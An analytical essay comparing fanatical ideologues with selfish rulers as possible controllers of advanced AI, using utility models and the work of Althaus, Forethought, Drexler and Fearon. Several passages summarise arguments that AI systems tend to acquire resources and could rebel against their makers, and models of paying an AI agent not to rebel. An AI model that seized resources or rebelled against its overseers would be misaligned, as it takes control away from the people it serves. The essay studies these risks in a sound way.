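# Fanatical ideologues versus selfish rulers as controllers of vast resources

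## The argument and the terms it uses

Writers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence have asked what would happen if a small group came to control the most capable AI systems and the wealth they produce. Much would depend on what the group wanted. Some rulers have mainly wanted things for themselves, while others have wanted to remake the world according to a doctrine or punish those who opposed it. One argument is that the ideologues would be more dangerous, because selfish rulers would have all the palaces, doctors and bodyguards they wanted long before they used up their resources, while people who want to purify the world could always use more.

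David Althaus and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of this view in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay published online in February 2026. Most of the essay is about other matters, such as war and the design of institutions, and only a short passage compares fanatics with selfish people. The argument is spread across several parts of the essay.

### The premises

Put together, it runs as follows.

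1. Selfish wants saturate: beyond some point, further resources add almost nothing to what a selfish person can enjoy.
2. Ideological and retributive wants do not saturate. (Retributivism is the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself, apart from any deterrence.)
3. As technology advances, outcomes depend more on what power-holders want and less on what they are able to do.
4. Therefore, given equal power, a zealot is more dangerous than an egoist.

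Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about human psychology, so experiments, surveys and history can all count for or against them. Economists would write them as utility functions, formulas for how much an agent values each amount of resources. Althaus and colleagues illustrate them with galaxies. They suppose that most people would be content with one or two for their own use, and that a frugal person might manage with a single solar system. An egoist has no interest in the remaining galaxies, but a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible to exist, would see leaving them empty as an enormous loss. This is a thought experiment, and Althaus and colleagues hedge its key claims with "presumably" and "seem".

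Premise 3 combines an empirical claim with a forecast. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen steeply since 1800, largely because people learned how to prevent them, and the essay extrapolates from that trend. A civilisation with near-complete control over its surroundings would suffer few accidents, so most of the remaining harm would be intentional. The past trend is reasonable evidence that technology reduces natural harms, but nobody can yet test the extrapolation to a civilisation that controls almost everything.

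Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if what fanatics want is bad for other people. A ruler with an unlimited desire to see others flourish might do them great good. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge this when they call sensitivity to scale arguably a feature of genuine moral concern. Their argument therefore also relies on claims about what fanatics in particular want. Some fanatics regard the suffering of their enemies as good. Many have what the essay calls "fussy" preferences, which rule out nearly every way of life except their own. Nazi ideology, for example, required the elimination of the Jews, so no arrangement could have satisfied both Nazis and Jews.

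The words "given equal power" also limit the argument to how much harm a ruler would do once in control, leaving open who is likely to gain it. The essay is fairly hopeful on that question, finding only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. However, it also suggests that fanatics may be somewhat more willing than others to attempt a coup, and better at carrying one out.

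### Selfish, malevolent and fanatical rulers

A *selfish ruler* is someone in power who mainly wants things like comfort, safety, long life and status for himself and those close to him. Such rulers can still do great harm. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State chiefly for profit, and his rule there is on the essay's list of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

Psychologists group four *malevolent traits* together: psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people coldly for gain) and sadism (pleasure in the pain of others). A person can have these traits without any ideology, as the serial killer Ted Bundy did. Althaus and colleagues regard most malevolent people as self-centred and opportunistic, and so probably easier to buy off than fanatics, who may be ready to die for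 their cause. But malevolence and fanaticism often occur in the same person. The leaders of fanatical movements have almost always shown malevolent traits strongly, and Althaus and colleagues cite Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot. Sadism fits the four-step argument badly because the sadist's desire is selfish but is directed at other people's pain.

In the essay, an *ideological fanatic*, or zealot, has three traits. The first is certainty about the facts and about right and wrong. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that "the Führer is always right", and the Khmer Rouge taught Cambodians that its ruling organisation could not make mistakes. The second is dividing humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", which may include anyone who departs from the doctrine on even a single point. Stalin had Trotskyists shot, although they were communists too. The third is a willingness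 to use any means, including mass killing.

All three come in degrees, and the essay holds that the worst cases need a high level of each. It describes a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" who holds Nazi beliefs only as probabilities, and so might still change his mind if the evidence went against him. Hatred has no effect without some willingness to use violence. Strong moral conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence.

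Philosophers also use "fanaticism" in a different sense. In expected-value theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If values have no upper limit, a large enough prize can make a gamble worth taking however small the chance of winning. Under a theory that accepts this, an agent should give up the certain rescue of a thousand people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some vastly greater number. Philosophers call such a theory fanatical, and Hayden Wilkinson defended the position in the journal *Ethics* in 2022. Someone who agrees with Wilkinson may be full of doubt, hate nobody and harm nobody. Both senses involve a scale of value with no upper limit, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse. From here on, "fanatic" means the ideological kind.

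### From Bentham to the 2026 essay

Althaus and colleagues open their passage on insatiable moral wants by quoting Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, who wrote that fanaticism "never sleeps" and "is never glutted". The line comes from a footnote in chapter 12 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789.

In that chapter, Bentham asked how far one bad act makes further bad acts likely. For a given person, he thought, this depends on how strong and how constant the motive is. Vengeance is much less constant than religious zeal, because "No man is always in a rage". A man who decides to kill heretics will be as inclined to do it next year as today, and his conscience will not hold him back, because he believes the killing is right. Piety, benevolence and honour can restrain greed and lust, but they do not restrain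 fanaticism. Bentham concluded that François Ravaillac, who assassinated Henry IV of France on religious principle, did more mischief than if he had killed the king out of revenge.

The quotation supports the modern argument less than it seems to. "Never glutted" describes a motive that persists after each act it produces, but Bentham did not claim that the fanatic's wants grow with his resources. In the same chapter, he counts the love of wealth, ease and life among the most powerful and constant motives, and says that a man who loves money today will probably love it at least as much tomorrow. That raises a difficulty for premise 1, although Bentham had highway robbers in mind, not people who control vast resources.

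The idea that an agent's appetite for resources affects how dangerous it is also comes from more recent work on AI. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and acquire resources unless their makers deliberately counteract the tendency. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that such drives need not lead to conflict when the AI is unsure of winning. The AI has to compare what it expects from cooperating with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one. If a modest share of resources would give it nearly everything it wants, it has little to gain from a risky attack. Shulman therefore suggested that, if nobody can make AI robustly safe, developers might at least build systems that modest resources would satisfy.

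Althaus and colleagues cite pages 4 to 6 of Shulman's paper when they write that moral preferences generally seem to take more resources to satisfy than selfish ones. Shulman's paper concerns the risk that AI systems will turn on humanity, and the 2026 essay applies the contrast to the people who may one day direct such systems.

Althaus had already set out part of the case in a shorter post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. (A "long reflection" is a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible.) The two sources are malevolence and fanaticism, and Althaus considers both more dangerous than "plain old selfishness", partly because fanatical doctrines forbid the questioning that might correct them. Sadists and zealots may also value suffering, whereas a selfish person merely tolerates it and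 might agree to reduce it in exchange for something else. The discussion under the post also quotes a 2023 interview in which Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, saw no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after becoming rich or powerful. The 2026 essay adds the three marks, a historical record and a survey on eternal punishment.

### Why AI could free a ruler from other people

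*Intent-aligned AI* does what the person directing it wants, whatever that is. Much AI safety research aims at this property because a system with its own goals could do great damage. But whether an obedient system does good or harm depends on the person giving the orders.

Rulers have always needed other people. A dictator depends on officers who may refuse to fire, clerks who may obstruct his orders, and workers who fund the state but can strike or leave. For this reason, as Althaus and colleagues note, a lone person or a small group could historically do little harm without controlling a state. Sufficiently capable AI would change that, because software could read intercepted messages, write propaganda and manage production, while machines under its direction did the fighting and the physical work. These machines would not desert or hesitate because they had relatives in the crowd. The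 few people giving the orders would not need to persuade, pay or frighten a population into carrying them out. They might also feel less reluctance to do harm. Althaus and colleagues remark that the crew who bombed Hiroshima could probably not have killed its inhabitants by hand, and that with powerful AI a person might inflict harm simply by answering a question about what he wants.

Such a ruler might also bring about *lock-in*, a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes permanent or nearly so. The most totalitarian regimes of the last century were already hard to remove from within. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Althaus and colleagues suggest that AI could strengthen surveillance and censorship, and that radical life extension or software copies of a ruler's brain could remove the relief that a dictator's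 death has usually brought.

These changes would help both egoists and zealots, and it is not clear which would gain more. Mass movements have given zealots followers who were ready to die, but that advantage matters less when machines do the fighting. Leopold's agents mutilated Congolese workers because his profits depended on their labour. A selfish ruler whose machines do all the work would not have that reason to coerce people, but would also have no economic reason to keep them fed. All of this assumes that the AI obeys, and developers could train systems to refuse to help with a coup.

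### The main objections

The premises are open to several objections. A selfish ruler's wants may have no limit, since a rival can always become richer, more famous or better armed. People who call for endless punishment or conquest may want far less of it when they have the means. Zeal may fade once a movement holds power and its founders die. Institutions, rather than rulers' values, may explain most of the difference between a murderous regime and a tolerable one.

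Others accept the premises but doubt the conclusion. Selfish consumption can cause vast suffering that nobody wants, as a commenter on Althaus's earlier post argued from the example of factory farming. A ruler who needs nobody may, out of indifference, let everyone else die. Some people with unlimited moral ambitions mean well, and a rule that kept all such people from power would also exclude those who would use power best. Real rulers mix greed, cruelty, vanity and belief so much that historians may never be able to tell which motive led them to kill.

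## How selfish and ideological wants grow with resources

How much a ruler takes depends partly on what one more unit of resources is worth to him. His wants are *linear* if each further unit is worth as much as the first, and *concave* if each is worth less than the one before. Premise 1 of the argument requires selfish wants to be *saturating*, which means concave with a ceiling. Everyday experience mostly supports the weaker claim that they are concave, since a thousand dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a beggar. A ruler whose wants are concave but have no ceiling may still fight for everything.

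### A sure share or a gamble

Suppose there are 1,000,000 planets worth having, and three rulers who value x of them in different ways:

- linear: u(x) = x
- logarithmic: u(x) = ln(1 + x)
- saturating: u(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. For the logarithmic ruler, each doubling of a large holding adds about the same satisfaction. The technology theorist Eric Drexler applies this scale to money in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, where going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as much of an improvement as going from $100 million to $200 million. The saturating ruler gets 63% of the satisfaction that planets can give him from the first planet, 95% from the first three, and 99.995% from the first ten.

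Suppose each of them can either take 10,000 planets for certain, which is 1% of the total, or fight for all 1,000,000, winning with probability p and ending up with nothing if he loses. This puts numbers on the comparison Shulman used to ask when an AI would turn on its makers. An agent who maximises expected utility fights when p × u(1,000,000) is greater than u(10,000).

| Wants | Value of 10,000 planets | Value of 1,000,000 planets | Fights if p exceeds | Sure holding worth as much as a 50% chance of everything |
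|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 500,000 planets |
| Logarithmic | 9.2 | 13.8 | 67% | 999 planets |
| Saturating | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost never | 0.7 planets |

The saturating ruler would fight only if his chance of winning were higher than 0.999..., with more than 4,300 nines. The logarithmic ruler also has concave wants, but everything is still worth 50% more to him than his sure share, so he fights if his chance is better than two in three. A ruler who values planets by their square root, which is also concave, is bolder still. The sure share is worth 100 to him and everything is worth 1,000, so he fights at any chance above 10%. We can therefore infer almost nothing from diminishing returns alone about whether a ruler would settle for a small share.

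More resources make the logarithmic ruler more cautious if his share stays at 1%. With a trillion planets, he would need an 83% chance of winning. The linear ruler would need a 1% chance however many planets there are.

The formula for the saturating ruler also assumes that a handful of planets gives him nearly all he could want. If we replace x with x/100,000, he still has a ceiling, but 10,000 planets give him less than a tenth of his maximum utility, so he fights whenever p exceeds 9.5%. Saturation makes a ruler cautious only if the share on offer takes him close to his ceiling.

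*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same function to AI agents and measures their holdings in dollars. In its main example, an agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and its overseers have a 51% chance of paying what they promise. It would accept about $394 instead of rebelling. An agent whose appetite for money has a scale 10,000 times larger would require about $3.94 million, and one with linear wants would require more than half the universe even if it trusted its overseers completely. The paper also suggests that few people attempt world conquest largely because they are risk-averse about resources. That may be right, but hardly anyone has had a realistic chance at it, and conscience or loyalty would stop some of those who did.

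### A selfish ruler with a faint cause

Few rulers care about nothing but themselves. Take the saturating ruler and give him one other interest, which could be a religion, a grudge or a taste for cruelty. He still values his own use of x planets at 1 − e^(−x), but he adds 0.000001 for each of the g planets he gives to the cause:

U = 1 − e^(−x) + 0.000001 g, where x + g = 1,000,000

His interest in the cause is very weak. His first planet is worth over 600,000 times as much to him for his own use as for the cause. But he keeps a planet only if it adds more than 0.000001 to his own enjoyment. When he has x planets, his enjoyment grows at a rate of e^(−x) per additional planet, which falls to 0.000001 when x = ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. He therefore keeps about 14 planets and gives the other 999,986 to the cause.

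| Planets he controls | Planets he keeps | Planets for the cause | Share for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 31% |
| 100 | 13.8 | 86.2 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 986.2 | 98.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,986.2 | 99.999% |

His values are the same in every row. With ten planets he behaves exactly like an egoist, so you couldn't tell from his spending that he cares about the cause at all, but with a million he spends like a devotee. He would still choose selfishly if he had to give up his first few planets for the cause, but "selfish" describes less and less of what he does as his resources grow. This makes it hard to judge a future ruler by his past, because he will have built up his record while resources were scarce.

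Weakening his interest in the cause hardly changes the outcome. If he cares about it a thousand times less, so that each planet given to it adds only a billionth, he keeps about 21 planets instead of 14, and the cause gets about seven fewer out of nearly a million.

Even a cause this faint makes him much readier to fight. Accepting the same offer of 10,000 planets is worth about 1.01 to him, nearly all of it from his own use. Winning everything is worth about 2.00, because at that scale the cause matters as much to him as all his own pleasures. He therefore fights whenever his chance of winning exceeds about 50.5%, whereas the purely selfish ruler would almost never fight. With a billion planets at stake and 1% again on offer, his threshold drops to 1.1%, close to the linear ruler's. If he could be sure of keeping his own 14 planets even in defeat, his threshold would be about 1% with only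 a million planets at stake. Whether a guaranteed share can keep such a ruler from fighting depends on the size of the prize as well as on how selfish he is.

The concentration of ownership also matters. If the million planets are divided among 100,000 people who all have this utility function, each person has ten. If they act separately, the cause gets nothing, because nobody has reached the threshold of 14. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) generalizes this result. For a family of utility functions with diminishing returns, a dictator spends more on a shared cause than many uncoordinated people with the same total wealth would, because one person runs out of private wants sooner than a whole population does. Coordination can reverse this ranking, because if each person's contribution brings in everyone else's, a small sacrifice produces a great deal of what they all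 value.

All of this depends on the ceiling on the ruler's selfish wants. If those wants are logarithmic instead, and his wants for the cause are unchanged, he keeps 999,999 of a million planets and gives away one. Most of his wealth would eventually go to the cause, but only once he had far more of it. With a billion planets, he would still keep only 999,999 and give the remaining 99.9% to the cause.

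A ruler who values some selfish spending linearly may never spend anything on his cause. In Forethought's main example, a single decision-maker with $100 trillion values ordinary comforts by the square root of what he spends on them, simulated copies of himself at 0.025 per dollar, and a widely shared moral cause at five trillionths per dollar. He spends $400 on comforts, the rest on copies, and nothing on the cause. A dollar spent on copies is worth five billion times as much to him as a dollar for the cause, however rich he is. Even if he couldn't make copies, he would spend all $100 trillion on comforts, because the square root flattens so slowly. When Forethought instead puts a hard cap on what the dictator can enjoy, he spends one unit on himself and the rest on the cause.

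People may not make such comparisons. Another of Forethought's models assumes that people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on causes, whatever a unit of success costs. This reportedly matches present behaviour, since people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely change how much they give. A ruler who had always spent a thousandth of his income on a grudge would spend 1,000 of the million planets on it. That could do terrible harm, but nearly all his planets would still go to other things. The two models' predictions for the very rich differ enormously, and nobody has ever been rich enough to test them. Forethought considers linear wants plausible and expects that, where people have them, they will determine most spending once everyone is extremely wealthy.

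### When the cause is punishment

Suppose the ruler's faint cause is punishing his enemies. In the simple model, the harm is proportional to the number of planets he devotes to it. When he controls ten planets, he devotes none to punishment. As his holdings grow from a hundred planets to a million, the harm grows more than 11,000-fold while his own consumption stays the same. A purely selfish ruler might also mistreat the people who served him, but he would want only enough servants to provide 14 planets' worth of comfort.

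A ruler could run out of people to punish, however. About eight billion people are alive today. If one planet could hold ten billion prisoners, a ruler who wanted to punish everyone would need less than one planet, and one who thought 1% of humanity deserved punishment would need less than a hundredth of a planet. Either ruler would have a use for more planets only if he wanted something beyond this punishment.

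In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues write that most people want to punish a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers and do not endorse truly extreme or permanent suffering. They think some fanatical ideologies could remove both limits. The set of wrongdoers may grow to include everyone who disagrees, and may keep growing. During the Terror in revolutionary France and Mao's Cultural Revolution, people competed to prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher measures. Althaus and colleagues call this a purity spiral and suggest that it could ensure there was always someone left to punish. A ruler with the technology to run minds as software might also create new victims, for example by copying his enemies.

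The other limit is on duration. Keeping a fixed number of people in pain for a million years would take little space, but the total suffering would grow every year. This is why Althaus and colleagues worry about fanatics who control only 1% of the accessible universe, and why they think advanced AI could let such fanatics inflict extreme suffering with relatively few resources. A retributive ruler can therefore be extremely dangerous without wanting many resources. A modest prison that operates forever may contain more suffering than all the wars in history, so his willingness to stop matters more than how many planets he wants.

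A ruler's kindness could outweigh his grudge, but only if it extends to the people he hates. Suppose he assigns a value of 0.000001 to each planet of punishment and −0.000002 to the suffering on it. He would then build no prisons. If his kindness covers only people he considers innocent, it does not protect the others, and the two motives compete for the surplus. In a linear model, the stronger motive gets all of it. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus takes some comfort that most people place a non-trivial value on the welfare of others, including animals. For most people this concern is currently too weak to outweigh the pleasure of eating meat, but Althaus hopes that technology will let people be kind while giving up much less. The remark is explicitly about "neutral" others, however, which excludes the people a fanatic regards as enemies.

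A large group, not just a single ruler, might agree to fund a cruel cause. Forethought gives the example of excessive punishment of wrongdoers, but does not expect such projects to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

### Selfish wants without a ceiling

Premise 1 seems most secure for food, houses and other things a human body can use. It is less secure for what a ruler might want once he had technology that does not yet exist.

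A selfish ruler might want copies of himself. If he would spend resources on one happy simulation of himself, he may value the thousandth just as much, and then his selfish wants would grow linearly with resources. Most people's wants today are not like this, according to Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, which also holds that most people care little about very distant galaxies. But it lists several ways in which people could come to want more. They might reflect on their values, satisfy their other wants and look for new ones, or gain technology that lets one person enjoy enormous resources directly. How much a ruler wants copies would depend largely on how he thinks about personal identity. If he regards a copy as himself, he has a selfish reason to make as many as he can, but if he sees it as someone else who resembles him, he may care no more about it than he would about a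 twin. A ruler who fills the universe with contented copies of himself takes resources that others could have used, but he has no interest in making anyone suffer.

Endless life is a less clear case. If each year of life takes the same resources and a selfish ruler values every year equally, his wants are linear, since twice the resources sustain him for twice as long. But people tend to discount the future. If he discounts it at a constant rate r, then T years of life are worth (1 − e^(−rT))/r to him, which again levels off as T grows. At a rate of 1% a year, the first 500 years account for more than 99% of the value of living forever. That suggests he would be content with a reserve for a few centuries. After living those centuries, though, he would care just as much about the next few and want to refill the reserve. He would therefore keep wanting more resources for as long as he lived,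 though never a million planets at once.

Abundance cannot supply rank. Suppose two rulers care only about their share of their combined holdings, so that one with x planets facing a rival with y planets has utility x/(x + y). With 500,000 planets each, both get one half. If all their holdings grow a thousandfold, both still get one half, because neither can rise unless the other falls. In an online discussion, Althaus agreed that zero-sum status games could become more common as scarcity recedes, but was less sure that the bitter politics of the United States already showed this, since the country is very unequal and has weak safety nets for its wealth. Safety from other people works much like rank, because the army a ruler needs depends on how strong his neighbours are, whereas a fixed amount of medicine can protect him from disease.

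The desire for rank gives a ruler with no rivals no reason to expand, because when y is zero, the formula's value is 1 whether he owns one planet or a million. He does have a reason to stop anyone else from catching up, and keeping others poor may be easier than growing richer himself. He could therefore do great harm while having little use for more planets. Some rulers also want admiration, which they have often sought through monuments and personality cults, and they may keep wanting more of it even after they have no rivals.

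### Ideological wants with limits

Ideological wants can have limits too. Some movements want a single territory and would demand nothing more if they got it. Some communities mainly want to follow their own laws at home and need more land only when their numbers grow. Moral ideals can also be large but finite. Forethought describes people it calls easygoers, who might want the Milky Way to contain a good society of the familiar kind and be almost indifferent to what happens outside it.

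The case that fanatics in particular are insatiable is weaker than it looks. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues write that most non-fanatical people are happy to settle for what is good enough, whereas fanatics are more likely to maximise and would ultimately aim to rearrange "every atom in the universe". Their historical examples of vast ambition include Hitler's thousand-year Reich, the global caliphate that Osama bin Laden and ISIS sought, and the communist hope of world revolution, but each of these goals could have been achieved on one planet. A later believer might interpret "the whole world" as every place where people live, or might be satisfied with Earth. Althaus and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, who found that people with stronger moral convictions were less tolerant and cooperative, but this doesn't show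 that such people want more as they gain more. Separate psychological studies have found that people's moral concern often hardly grows with the scale of a problem.

A limited want can still make someone more dangerous than a linear one would. The Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism. Suppose a ruler values sole control of that hill at 1 and everything else at 0. He would turn down 10,000 planets to fight for any chance of winning the hill, however small, but he would never fight if the offer included it, because the hill alone would satisfy him completely. A doctrine that cannot tolerate a single heretic anywhere has the same effect on a much larger scale, because its believers value complete victory at 1 and anything short of it at 0. Neither the ruler nor the believers fit the comparison of linear with concave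 wants, and the size of a share matters to them only if it includes what they care about.

A selfish ruler mostly cares about what he has, while a zealot often cares about what other people do. The zealot may use almost nothing himself, yet insist that nobody on any planet eat pork, draw the prophet or own land. His demands apply to more people as the population grows and settles new planets. Forethought gives a peaceful example in people who want space to stay pristine. Each additional planet matters to them as much as the last, although they would not use any of them. The wide scope of such wants is probably a better reason to accept premise 2 than the idea that zealots consume a lot.

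### What an indifferent ruler does with the rest

Even if premise 1 is right and a ruler has no use for more than 14 planets, he might still refuse to let anyone else have the other 999,986. Under the saturating formula, he gains almost nothing by keeping them and nothing by giving them away, so the slightest selfish consideration can decide what he does. If he thought that letting other people settle those planets would raise his chance of being overthrown by one in a billion, he would leave them empty. If people already lived there and posed the same risk, and killing them had no downside for him, the same calculation would favour killing them.

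Even a faint kindness would change this. If he values each planet where other people live well at 0.000001, the surplus becomes worth nearly 1 to him, about a billion times more than the risk. How an egoist with vast resources would treat everyone else thus depends almost entirely on whether he has some small concern for them. We can't infer that concern from saturation, which ensures only that his own appetites would compete with it very little.

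If several people share power, those who want the surplus can bargain for it. Forethought imagines an auction of space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies but have little interest in the rest, so distant space is cheap and goes to people with linear wants. Some of them, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas, would fill it with flourishing societies of many kinds. The others are rivals who want something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or empty space. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the future achieves a fraction B/(B + R) of its possible value. In one illustration, only one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, but these two groups decide what happens to most of the universe because the easygoers have so little interest in it.

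The auction also depends on the bidders respecting one another's property, and a sole ruler doesn't need to bargain with anyone. A pure egoist might leave a million planets empty, even if he treated everyone alive generously. The philosopher MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what was possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would worry much less about empty planets than about planets used by a ruler with a grudge.

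## Buying off a ruler with a guaranteed share

If a selfish ruler would be content with a few planets, other people could simply give them to him. The proposal is to promise a share of the coming abundance to everyone who might be able to seize power, such as generals, heads of state and the owners of AI companies. The share would be so large that they would gain little from a coup and could lose everything. This wouldn't require anyone's character to change. But other people would have to keep the promise after the ruler had lost the means to enforce it. The offer may also fail with a zealot, who may want something that nobody can give him.

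### Drexler's case for sharing

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler starts with two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources, so each can gain only what the other loses. He then supposes that the stock grows a thousandfold. If each party has half today and they share the growth equally, each ends up with 1,000 times what it had. If one grabs 90% of the new total, it ends up with 1,800 times what it had. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, sharing is worth about 10 doublings and grabbing about 10.8. On this scale, grabbing adds less than a tenth to the gain from sharing, and it risks a war.

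Growth discourages fighting only if fighting puts the growth at risk. For a ruler with logarithmic wants, moving from half to 90% of the stock is worth about 0.85 of a doubling, whether or not the stock grows. If the loser of a fight keeps 10% of whatever exists, such a ruler would fight if his chance of winning exceeded 73%, with or without thousandfold growth. If the stock would grow a thousandfold in peace but losing would leave him with only what he has today, he would need a 92% chance. Abundance is therefore a much weaker deterrent if AI lets one side win quickly and cleanly.

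Drexler acknowledges this property of the logarithmic formula in a note, and relies instead on the observation that most people would be far more eager to double their present income than to double a huge windfall. That seems right for a single decision made now, before the windfall arrives. A ruler who has grown used to the windfall may feel differently, and Drexler accepts that a series of small decisions differs from one big one. He also accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He is more hopeful about security, and maintains that one party's greater wealth need not threaten another's safety, but he leaves the argument to future work.

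### Trade between people with different values

The parties can split different resources in different proportions. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss *moral trade*, in which parties with different values each give up what matters less to them for what matters more. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in exchange for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved. Similarly, people with conventional ideals might keep the Milky Way while a small group of utilitarians took all the other accessible galaxies. Each group would get nearly the best future it could imagine. Groups could also trade because they want different kinds of star system, want resources at different times, or differ in how much risk they will accept.

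MacAskill and Moorhouse call two sets of values *resource-compatible* if the same resources could almost fully satisfy both. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could agree to create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Two believers who want the same galaxy devoted to different gods can't combine their goals this way. Each would probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other believer, even though the two believers' values look more alike. Parties whose wants are linear and very specific also gain little from trading with each other, because neither has anything it would gladly give up.

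On this account, a small share should satisfy a selfish ruler, since his palaces and doctors leave nearly everything free for other uses. The same should be true of a zealot who only wants to live under his own law in his own territory. But a zealot who cannot tolerate heresy anywhere has values incompatible with almost everyone else's, and Althaus and colleagues think this is typical of fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that fanatics may regard any trade as a betrayal, and offers of money can even backfire.

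A zealous ruler who wants to punish people poses a worse problem, because he could fill his share with prisons. The deal would then produce the harm it was supposed to prevent. Other parties could make the share conditional on how he treats the people inside it, but they would need to inspect it and be able to take it back, and he might refuse those terms.

The timing of the agreement also matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who bargain now might get most of what they want from ordinary comforts, but once they are very rich, no modest amount will satisfy the wants they have left. That is a reason to make agreements early. But a ruler who cares only slightly about a cause could sign early in good faith and regret it later, when he has all the comforts he can use and still wants planets for it.

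### Why a deal might fail

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that wars are puzzling because they destroy things both sides want. Suppose a ruler has a 60% chance of seizing everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. If both sides value resources linearly, fighting is worth 50% of the prize to the ruler and 30% to his opponents. Both would do better with any agreement that gave him between 50% and 70%. A ruler who was almost certain to win would demand almost everything. The others could buy him off with a small share only if he had little use for more.

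Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties might fail to agree. The parties may hide their strength and misjudge each other's, they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Althaus and colleagues see little reason to think fanaticism worsens the first problem, but they argue it worsens the other two.

Few things are literally indivisible. Control of the most capable AI system might be if only one party can give it orders, but the parties could still divide the wealth it produces or require one another's consent before using it. More often, people treat something as indivisible because they hold it sacred, and they sometimes relent under enough pressure. Imperial Japan's government arguably regarded surrender as an unthinkable disgrace. It held out after losing its navy, its air force and Hiroshima, but surrendered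 after the second atomic bomb.

Leaders who compromise on a sacred issue may also lose control of their followers. Yigal Amir, a Jewish extremist, murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 because Rabin was willing to compromise over land. If someone buys off the head of a fanatical movement, the movement may therefore carry on under a new leader. A selfish ruler's guards and officials mostly want to be paid, so a deal with the ruler could cover them too.

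The problem of trust affects every kind of ruler. A general who trades his army for a pension then depends on people who no longer have reason to fear him and may decide he never deserved the pension. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Finland, which went to war with the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it could not trust the Soviets to stop at the territory they were demanding. Any land Finland gave up would have made the next demand harder to refuse.

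MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. If so, a ruler could hand over power and be sure of his share. But everyone would first have to trust the system that enforced the contracts, and whoever controlled that system would hold much of the power the deal was meant to divide. The strong defences Drexler hopes for could be an alternative, because a ruler who could defend his own share wouldn't have to rely on anyone's promise. But nobody could then stop him from mistreating the people within his share.

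People who want to buy off a ruler must also have something to offer him. Once he has seized everything, they have nothing he could not take, so they have to make the deal beforehand, when most of the wealth does not exist yet. They would be asking him to give up a real chance of power now for a claim on future production, which a later government might tax, dilute or cancel.

### Threats, promises and extortion

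Althaus and colleagues suggest that people believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises. If a man who thinks you are evil says he will kill you unless you help him, you have good reason to believe him. If he promises to reward you instead, you might wonder why he would keep faith with someone he thinks deserves to suffer. A zealot could therefore extract concessions by threatening people, but he would struggle to get them by promising to behave well in return.

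The idea is plausible, but Althaus and colleagues offer no measurements. Their main example is Nazi Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, which broke the pact the two countries had signed in 1939. The invasion shows that a fanatical regime broke a promise, but not that anyone had doubted the promise. Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of the attack, so people may sometimes trust fanatics too much.

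A guaranteed share could also show people that being dangerous brings rewards. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he does, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. A general who accepts planets in return for not staging a coup differs somewhat from Alice, since he might have wanted power for its own sake. But if only people with armies receive planets, more people will want armies. North Korea already benefits somewhat from being dangerous. Althaus and colleagues note that, although its economy is worth only about $30 billion, other countries tolerate its abuses partly because it could do enormous damage to anyone who intervened.

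One way to avoid rewarding threats would be to promise everyone, dangerous or not, the same generous share. That might be enough for egoists whose wants saturate, because they would have little use for more. But a ruler with linear wants would still demand a share based on his strength.

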